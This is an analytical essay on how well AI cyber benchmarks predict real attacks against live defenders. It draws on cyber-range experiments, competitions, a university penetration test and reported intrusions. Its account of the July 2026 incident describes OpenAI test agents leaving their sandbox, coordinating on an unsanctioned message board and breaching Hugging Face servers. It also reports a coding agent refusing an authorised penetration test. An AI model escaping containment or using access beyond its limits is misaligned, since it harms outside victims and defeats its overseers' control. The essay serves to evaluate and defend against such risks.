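OpenAI made a stronger claim about well-protected systems in September 2026, when it placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity. This is a level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing dangerous capabilities. A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown vulnerabilities of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems and write working exploits for them without human help.
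- It can plan and carry out a complete, novel attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

In August OpenAI said only that it could not rule out this level. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) then made Astra the first model to receive the designation. OpenAI claims that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

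Astra scored 100% on the ExploitBench benchmark, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that Astra may have seen some of these vulnerabilities in training. In one task, Astra could not exploit the assigned vulnerability, so it recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 newer vulnerabilities, and Astra still did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol.

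Two longer tests are more persuasive. Human experts supervised Astra but didn't suggest where to look. In one test, Astra took 29 hours to develop a working attack on a build of a widely used browser that lacked some of the public release's protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public release. In the other test, it took less than 12 hours to find flaws in a hardened operating system and use one to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

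"Hardened" here describes software with built-in protections that make flaws difficult to exploit. A hardened system can still be a static target, as the browser was in this test. Nobody repaired it during the 41 hours Astra spent on it or tried to shut Astra out after a failed attempt. The evidence mainly supports the first condition, which is enough for the designation. OpenAI uses the designation to decide which safeguards a model needs, and a cautious company could reasonably act on this evidence. The same evidence is much less useful for predicting whether Astra would get past a security team.

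In an outside test by the security laboratory Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, including some that involved finding previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's claim about many well-protected systems. The two organizations may have meant different things by "hardened", and they also tested under different conditions. OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents for its expert-led tests, while Irregular's tests had no public internet access.

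Irregular also reported average success rates of 100% in simulated network attacks and 52% in evasion. Evasion is probably the more relevant skill against a live defender.

### The same attacker with and without defenders

The most direct evidence on live defenders comes from Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. They ran the same attacker on the same networks with and without AI defenders. The attacker was Claude Opus 4.6 in Alias Robotics' CAI harness, and it had no network map or passwords. The defenders could watch for intrusions, change passwords and block traffic during the attack, so both sides could adapt.

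The first experiments used MHBench, an open-source platform, with sessions of 60 minutes. Without defenders, Opus 4.6 captured 67 of 164 flags across eight simulated networks. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues then added defenders to two of the networks:

| Defence | Flags captured, 6 machines | Flags captured, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
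| One agent on each machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent with control of all machines | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

Opus 4.6 itself and alias2-mini, a much smaller model for use on a company's own hardware, were each tested as the defender in every arrangement. The results were the same for both except in one of the three single-machine arrangements on the larger network, where the attacker took 21 flags from Opus and 20 from alias2-mini.

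Defending one machine achieved little because the attacker had other ways in. The smaller network had two web servers with the same vulnerability. The defender secured one within five minutes, so the attacker entered through the other and used stolen keys and a default password to reach all four databases. The larger network had ten such web servers and ten similar employee machines. Defending one of its databases made no difference, because the attacker never found the route to the databases even without a defender. The paper reports that this defence protected 33% of the flags, although the attacker took 20, as many as with no defender.

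Luck can't explain the difference between partial and full coverage. The attacker captured no flags in the eight sessions where every machine had a defender, and at least four in each of the other ten. But the sessions involved only two networks, and the attacks on both relied on the same kinds of weakness.

### Winning by cutting the network off

The defenders' method makes the zeros less impressive. On the larger network, the defenders set the machines' firewalls to drop all traffic by default, which made every server unreachable to customers and employees as well as the attacker.

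Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues counted only flags on MHBench, so the defenders lost nothing by isolating the network. In an attack/defence contest that scores availability, they would have lost points at every check. The result of 0 of 30 therefore shows that an agent with full control can isolate a network before an intruder does much damage. That could be useful in an emergency, but the result doesn't show that the agent could protect a network while people were using it.

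Some of the smaller effects had the same cause. With one defended machine on the larger network, the lowest count was 18 flags instead of 20. In that session, Opus blocked all traffic to a web server before allowing its own connection, which locked it out and took the server offline. As a result, the attacker could not reach that server or one employee's machine.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that ranges with AI defenders will remain useful tests as models improve, because attackers and defenders will benefit from the same advances. The MHBench results don't yet support this. With every machine defended, the attacker scored zero against both defending models, the lowest possible score. If the servers were unreachable, a better attacker would also score zero.

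On the larger network, a single Opus agent controlling all 30 machines achieved the same result as 30 separate agents, but cost $1.31 per session rather than $63.

### Two larger scenarios

The other experiments used two unpublished scenarios from CYBER RANGES, a company that supplies exercises to military, government and business clients. One simulates a technology company's network, and the other simulates the separate networks of a healthcare provider and a government agency. The attacker succeeded by gaining full control of a machine. The defender started 30 minutes before the attacker and had a map of the network, administrator passwords for every machine and access to the monitoring system.

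The sessions, including those without a defender, went as follows:

| Scenario | Defender | Length of session | Machines taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology company | None | 5 h 04 min | 6 of 13 |
| Technology company | None | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| Technology company | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 09 min | 6 of 13 |
| Technology company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Two organisations | None | 4 h 10 min | 3 of 15 |
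| Two organisations | None | 11 h 24 min | 8 of 15 |
| Two organisations | None | 10 h 05 min | 3 of 15 |
| Two organisations | None | 22 h 18 min | 16 (some outside the original 15) |
| Two organisations | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
| Two organisations | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

At the technology company, Opus as defender changed all the users' passwords and blocked the address from which the attacker was guessing them. But it left the factory password on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in there, found a record of the commands that had changed the passwords, and read an administrator's new password from it. It then copied the password data for every account. A static test can't contain this kind of interaction, because the attacker used information that the defender created during the contest.

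Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that Opus tripled the time the attacker needed and reduced the number of machines lost by 45%. Both figures compare the defended session with the more successful of two undefended ones. In the other undefended session, the attacker took six machines, the same number as in the defended session, although crashing workstations had held it back. The time is also ambiguous, because the attacker copied the password data about four and a half hours into the 12-hour defended session and by then had the means to control most of the network. Opus probably slowed the attack, but a single defended session can't show by how much.

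In the scenario with two organisations, Opus detected the attacker after 32 minutes and blocked it 16 minutes later. The attacker spent the next six hours trying to get around the block and failed. Comparing the 0 machines taken with a defender to the 16 taken without one overstates the defender's effect, because the attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take 16. In the first undefended session, which was shorter than the defended one, it took three.

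The session with alias2-mini casts more doubt on the result. This defender put its firewall rules on its own machine instead of on the firewalls the attacker faced. It also monitored the internal network while the attacker was outside it, and it never detected the attack. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute the attacker's failure to existing strong passwords and limits on login attempts. The same protections were presumably there in the undefended sessions, when the attacker took over machines. The session therefore looks much like an undefended one in which the attacker happened to fail, and similar luck may have helped Opus.

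### The defender's advantages

Real defenders know their own networks, so giving a defender maps and administrator passwords is reasonable. A 30-minute warning is harder to justify as a model of a surprise attack. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call the warning critical to Opus's success in the two-organisation scenario, because the firewall rules were in place before the attacker's first scans arrived.

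Information may matter more than the choice of model. *Blue wins if we cheat (and that's fair)* (Khanna, 2026), a conference talk abstract, describes an AI attacker and an AI defender in a simulated company network. The defender lost badly when it had only general knowledge of security. Khanna attributes the loss to missing information about the network, not to the model. The abstract gives no figures, but if Khanna is right, a capability score would not measure the factor that decided the contest.

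The attacker's behaviour also helped the defenders. Despite instructions to be stealthy, it scanned and guessed passwords so noisily that it set off thousands of alerts. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues accept that their results probably overstate how well the defenders would detect a more careful intruder.

Information could also leak from the defender to the attacker. In one trial, the attacker found the defender's instructions on a machine that both agents shared, and used the administrator passwords in them to bypass the defence entirely. The researchers then moved the two agents to separate machines. This change could have reversed the result even though the two models stayed the same.

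### A poor attacker that could defend

The results for alias2-mini are the most direct evidence on whether an attack score can predict defence. As an attacker, it captured none of the 164 flags on MHBench. On Dante, a practice network of 15 machines with no defender, it captured 1 of 27 flags, while Opus 4.6 captured 14. From these scores, one would have expected alias2-mini to be a far worse defender than Opus.

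On MHBench it did just as well, and it finished its initial work faster, in 3 to 5 minutes compared with 4 to 15. At the technology company it noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for Opus, and it removed malware from an earlier intrusion that Opus had left alone. But it changed no passwords, not even the factory ones on the monitoring system, and it locked itself out in the fourth hour. The attacker took 11 machines, as many as in the better undefended session. The attacker had already copied the password data after 1 hour and 44 minutes, so the lockout came too late to be the main cause of the loss.

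Attack scores may have been so misleading on MHBench because attacks take many steps. Suppose one model gets each step right 95% of the time and another 80%. In a ten-step attack without retries, the first would succeed 60% of the time and the second 11%. If defence takes only one step, such as blocking all traffic, their success rates would be 95% and 80%. A test of long attacks can therefore greatly exaggerate the difference between two models in a simple defensive job.

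Equal results on MHBench also don't prove equal ability. Any agent that could block all traffic in time would have had a perfect record, so the test couldn't measure whether Opus was better at anything harder. At the technology company, the defender had to work out which passwords mattered and where an intruder might find them. The model with the better attack score defended better there, as one would expect if attack and defence share some skills.

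That comparison rests on one session for each defender. The attacker took 6 machines from Opus and 11 from alias2-mini, but its two sessions without a defender also ended with 6 and 11. The difference between the models could be ordinary variation, although their handling of passwords gives some reason to think it was real. Two defending models are too few to measure how strongly attack and defence are correlated, but the experiments do show that a model can fail completely as an attacker and still carry out a simple defence.

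Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had a commercial interest in that finding. Several work for Alias Robotics and others for CYBER RANGES, though the paper declares no competing interests. The researchers attribute alias2-mini's failure at the technology company largely to instructions written for Opus. They suggest that instructions adapted to the smaller model could close the gap, but they did not test any.

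## Competitions with people, tests on working networks and reported intrusions

Researchers can run the same attack with and without a defender on a cyber range, but seldom in competitions, tests on working networks or real intrusions. However, these settings include things that ranges leave out, such as human opponents who want to win and security staff who are off duty at weekends.

### Claude in student and professional competitions

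Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) reports Claude's results in seven events between February and June 2025. Five were sets of puzzles. The other two were rounds of the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC), in which teams keep a vulnerable network running while the organisers' hackers attack it. Both sides could adapt during these rounds.

| Competition | Format | Claude's place | Puzzles solved |
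|---|---|---|---|
| CCDC qualifier | Live defence, 8 hours | 10th of 28 | – |
| PicoCTF | Puzzles for school students | 297th of 10,460 | 32 of 41 |
| Hack The Box, AI against humans | Puzzles | 30th of 161 | 19 of 20 |
| CCDC regional round | Live defence, 16 hours | 6th of 9 | – |
| PlaidCTF | Very hard puzzles | – | 0 |
| DEF CON qualifier | Very hard puzzles | – | 0 |
| Airbnb | Puzzles for technology companies | 39th of about 180 | 15 of 30 |

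Claude finished between the top 3% and the top 22% in the three puzzle events where it solved anything, but in the top 36% and the top 67% in the CCDC rounds. Puzzle results seem to overstate how well Claude defends a network, though rank also depends on who else enters. Over a third of the PicoCTF teams solved nothing, while the nine teams in the CCDC regional round had all qualified for it. Claude's result in one puzzle event was also a poor predictor of its result in another. Within a few weeks it solved 95% of one set and none of another, although neither involved an opponent.

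In neither CCDC event did Claude compete under the same conditions as the human teams. In the qualifier, the attackers targeted Claude less aggressively than they targeted the human teams, and Anthropic had accidentally given it an outdated tool for running commands. In the regional round it had better tools but, unlike the human teams, didn't have to protect physical devices such as security cameras. Anthropic reports that Claude kept its services running through attacks that disrupted the human teams' services more. It still came sixth, so it presumably lost points in other parts of the contest.

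Some of Claude's failures came from the length of the CCDC rounds. One server played an animation of an aquarium whenever anyone logged in. Its text filled Claude's working memory, so the harness summarised the contents and started afresh, and Claude lost track of its attempt to log in. In a qualifying round, Claude eventually stopped working and wrote mock philosophy about the nature of security. A short puzzle would probably not expose either problem. Newer models handle long tasks better (Claude Opus 4.6 defended a range for more than 12 hours), so such failures may now be rarer.

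Anthropic doesn't name the version of Claude it entered, so these placings can't be compared with benchmark scores for the same model.

### Puzzle tournaments with AI teams

Claude's 30th place came in one of two tournaments in March 2025 for which Palisade Research, an AI safety group, organised the AI entries. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes both tournaments, which were static tests.

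For the first competition, Palisade set 20 puzzles and expected AI to solve about half, based on how one of its own agents had done on older puzzles. That agent solved 14 of the new puzzles, which could be luck, but four of the seven agents solved 19. The forecast was too low mainly because other teams built better harnesses. Longer work didn't obviously make a harness better, since one of the four teams that solved 19 had spent about 500 hours on its harness and another had spent 17.

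The second tournament, Cyber Apocalypse, began five days after the first ended and had 62 puzzles. Two agents that had each solved 19 of 20 did very differently this time:

| Agent | First tournament | Cyber Apocalypse | Place in Cyber Apocalypse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 of 20 | 20 of 62 | 859th |
| Palisade's version of Claude Code | 19 of 20 | 5 of 62 | 2,496th |

About two-thirds of the new puzzles required the agent to interact with an outside machine, and Palisade had not designed its harness for that. Even if the agent could attempt only the remaining 21 or so, it solved no more than a quarter of them, so the new puzzles must also have been harder. The first tournament had been too easy to show any difference between the two agents.

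AI agents have since become common in human competitions. Hack The Box (2026) announced in August that 68% of the top 25 teams had used them in its Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, another static puzzle competition, this one for companies' security teams. *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, the brief behind the announcement, gives a more cautious picture. It reports that 17 of the top 25 teams and 16 of the next 75 had registered accounts for agents, but only 46 of the 93 agent accounts were active. Agents earned 4.6% of all points. Hack The Box accepts that the figures don't prove that agents made teams better, since strong teams may adopt new tools sooner.

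A separate Hack The Box competition, NeuroGrid, compared teams with and without AI in November 2025. The best human-only team solved all 36 puzzles and the best AI team solved 32. But according to Hack The Box, 958 human-only teams took part and only 120 AI teams, so if the two groups had been equally good, a human-only team would still have come first about 89% of the time. Across all active teams, those with AI solved 3.2 times as large a share of the puzzles as those without, and in the top 5% the ratio was 1.7. Many of the AI teams also had people directing the agents. The published summaries don't break the results down by model, so it's unclear whether models with higher benchmark scores did better.

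Puzzles are becoming less useful even for measuring skill at attacking. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a report from the research institute RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) returned to puzzles that most human participants in an earlier study had failed to solve, even with eight hours and the help of chatbots from August 2025. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, solved each puzzle in under an hour, with prompts that contained no real security knowledge. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders who can detect and counter an attack, but warn that such tests cost much more and that the results depend on how good the defenders are.

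### ARTEMIS on a university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) used the working computer-science network of a large university, with about 8,000 machines, instead of puzzles. They paid ten security professionals to look for vulnerabilities and gave several AI agents the same task. All of them started with an ordinary student's access. The researchers compared the first ten hours of the longest agent runs with up to ten hours of work by each person.

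Their own agent, ARTEMIS, is a harness in which one model assigns tasks to other models and a separate module checks their findings. Each valid finding earned points for technical difficulty and up to eight more for severity. The better of two versions of ARTEMIS scored 95.2 points, behind one person with 111.4 and ahead of the other nine. It made 9 valid findings and would have ranked third by that count, behind two people with 13 each.

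The university's IT staff knew about the test and did not intervene to stop ARTEMIS or the human testers. The network kept its usual protections, including firewalls, regular patching and, on more sensitive machines, intrusion detection. But when an action set off an alarm that would normally lead to a block, the staff approved it by hand. A real attack might have ended at any of these points. The approvals helped the human testers as well as ARTEMIS, so they may have affected the ranking less than they affected how much each contestant achieved.

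Lin and colleagues also report Cybench scores, which makes this one of the few field tests that can be compared with a benchmark:

| Harness | Model | Cybench | Points on the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 45.9% | 19.4 |
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 23.6 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | – | 38.6 |
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 48.6% | 53.2 |
| ARTEMIS | Claude Sonnet 4, with several supervising models | – | 95.2 |
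| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 0 |

With the CyAgent harness, GPT-5 did better than Claude Sonnet 4 on Cybench but worse on the network. This reversal is weak evidence because each agent ran only once and the 4.2-point gap on the network is smaller than the eight points an agent earns for the severity alone of one critical vulnerability.

The evidence for an effect of the harness is stronger. Switching GPT-5 from CyAgent to ARTEMIS raised its Cybench score by about one puzzle, which Lin and colleagues attribute to chance, but nearly tripled its points on the network. One likely reason is that ARTEMIS kept working for the full period, while Codex stopped on its own in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in under two hours. Continuing to work helps less on Cybench, where a puzzle ends once the agent has the flag, than on a network of 8,000 machines, where there are always more places to look.

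Claude Code scored zero because it refused the task, although ARTEMIS used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, for much of its work. A forecaster could not have predicted from the model's Cybench score which of these results to expect.

The better version of ARTEMIS also beat the GPT-5 version by 42 points. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the models' knowledge of security, but both Claude models in the better version, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, had scored lower than GPT-5 on Cybench. The better version switched between five supervising models, so variety may have helped it more than any one model's ability.

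ARTEMIS missed some vulnerabilities that people found. Lin and colleagues gave the GPT-5 version hints of varying detail about four of these. It found each vulnerability at least once, so its main difficulty was probably knowing what to look for. A puzzle removes most of that difficulty, because the solver knows that it contains a weakness. ARTEMIS also struggled with graphical interfaces, so it missed a critical vulnerability that 80% of the people found. But it broke into an old server that the people had given up on because their browsers would not load its login page.

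### An espionage campaign against about thirty organisations

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in which hackers were using its Claude Code tool to carry out attacks. It attributes the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group tried to break into roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in "a small number of cases". Anthropic published its full report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, in November 2025.

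If the small number was three, for example, the success rate was 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 27%. That range is too wide to test most forecasts. The group also chose its own targets. Anthropic disrupted the campaign, so the rate might have been higher with more time.

These organisations presumably had security teams that could respond, which would make the attacks adaptive contests. But Anthropic saw the campaign mainly through the attackers' use of Claude, which is poor evidence of what each victim did. Anthropic was also an opponent, and no range includes one like it, because the provider of a hosted model can cut off an attacker whom the target hasn't noticed. Claude Code is a harness that can run different models, so its name alone doesn't identify which benchmark score to compare with the outcome.

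### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym on models without their usual safeguards, in an environment that should have had no open connection to the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got out, found login details that other people had left exposed online, and used them to look for material related to the test. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Other attempts failed, including one agent's attempt to get wider access from a server it had compromised.

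OpenAI had several chances to notice what was happening:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and finds forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | An alarm reveals agents scanning the internal network; staff on call advise that the test can continue |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders find that agents control an internal software server; they take it offline and block the known routes |
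| July 7 | Hacking tests resume |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| July 19 | A new alarm leads OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion, tells Hugging Face and starts to contain them |

On July 5 and 6, OpenAI closed the routes it knew about, but the agents found another within about a day after the tests resumed. Similarly, a new attacker got past KataGo's first patch.

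OpenAI's monitoring raised alarms on June 27 and July 5, but the on-call staff who responded did not realise how serious the problem was. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. The outcome thus depended heavily on the staff's judgement, which no capability score for the agents or for a defending model would measure.

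Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the intrusion from the victim's side. The intrusion was flagged by a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face says it detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so the agents probably had a day or more before anyone responded. Staff then closed the vulnerabilities, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. They also changed the alarms so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day of the week. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 20, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI asked about.

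Hugging Face could not use the strongest models for its investigation because the safeguards on hosted commercial models blocked requests that contained real attack commands. The attacking agents had no such restriction. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run itself, and used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Regardless of the models' benchmark scores, a forecast that assumed each side would use the best available model would have been wrong about the defender.

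It is unclear how much Hugging Face's response helped end the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that activity wound down after many of the agents' runs stopped on July 12. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, doesn't know why the runs stopped. Its investigation did not cover OpenAI's response, so the account of alarms and repairs relies on OpenAI's own statements.

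METR provides independent evidence of the attack's scale. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not sanctioned, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Together, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to inform the others. Most hacking benchmarks score agents that work separately, so their scores would not reflect the benefits of such cooperation even if they measured each agent's skill perfectly.

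Two models took part. An internal research model did most of the damage, but public benchmark tables don't cover it because OpenAI never released it. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, has published scores, including on AISI's ranges and Irregular's challenges. OpenAI describes the two models as comparable in scale but says it trained the internal model for persistence and for working with other agents. That training may explain why the internal model did more damage, though the number of agents running each model could also matter.

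Attackers can also benefit from what earlier attackers leave behind. On July 19, agents running a third model found a key and code from earlier activity on an OpenAI server and used them to regain administrator access. Similarly, in Sperisen and colleagues' puzzles, one model saved time by building on a different model's progress. Benchmarks normally start each attempt on a clean machine, so their scores exclude this advantage.

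### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports are a biased sample of attacks, because most failures never become public. Suppose one model breaches 30 of every 100 organisations it attacks and another breaches 3. If every breach leads to a report but only 5% of failed attacks do, the reports will show these results:

| | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 100 |
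| Breaches, all reported | 30 | 3 |
| Failed attacks reported | 3.5 | 4.85 |
| True success rate | 30% | 3% |
| Success rate in the reports | 90% | 38% |

A tenfold difference between the models would look slightly more than twofold, and both models would seem far more successful than they are. If no failures became public, both would appear to succeed every time.

The bias can also go the other way. Victims can't report intrusions they don't detect, so the most skilful attacks may be missing from the reports. Companies may keep quiet about incidents or fail to look for them. Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed only in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that their own models had hacked real systems during testing.

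Anthropic's figure of about thirty targets is unusually informative because it includes failed attacks. A model's provider can see attacks that the targets repelled, even if the targets didn't know who was behind them. But a provider sees only the use of its own models, so no provider will count an attacker who runs an open-weight model on private machines.

Differences between victims can also distort comparisons between models. A strong model might breach 20% of well-defended organisations and 60% of poorly defended ones, while a weak model breaches 5% and 40%. The strong model is better against both. But if nine-tenths of its targets are well defended and nine-tenths of the weak model's are poorly defended, the strong model succeeds 24% of the time overall and the weak one about 37%. A ranking based on overall success rates would then be wrong even with a complete list of attacks, unless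 the list recorded how well defended each victim was and the ranking took that into account.

A defender also may not know which model the attacker is using. When Hugging Face published its account, it could not say whether the attacker had used a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one. Without that model's score, Hugging Face could not have used even a benchmark that predicted intrusions perfectly.

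Nobody repeats a real intrusion with a weaker model to see whether the result changes. The closest thing to a comparison is the Hugging Face attack, in which two models worked on the same targets during the same days, but they shared information. One GPT-5.6 agent read protected data using a credential it had found on the message board, so its success isn't evidence of what the model would have achieved alone.

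Lin and colleagues suggest building copies of real networks that researchers could attack repeatedly. They could run the same attack with a stronger and a weaker model against a working security team. The team would learn from whichever attack came first, so the researchers would need to use several teams and vary the order.
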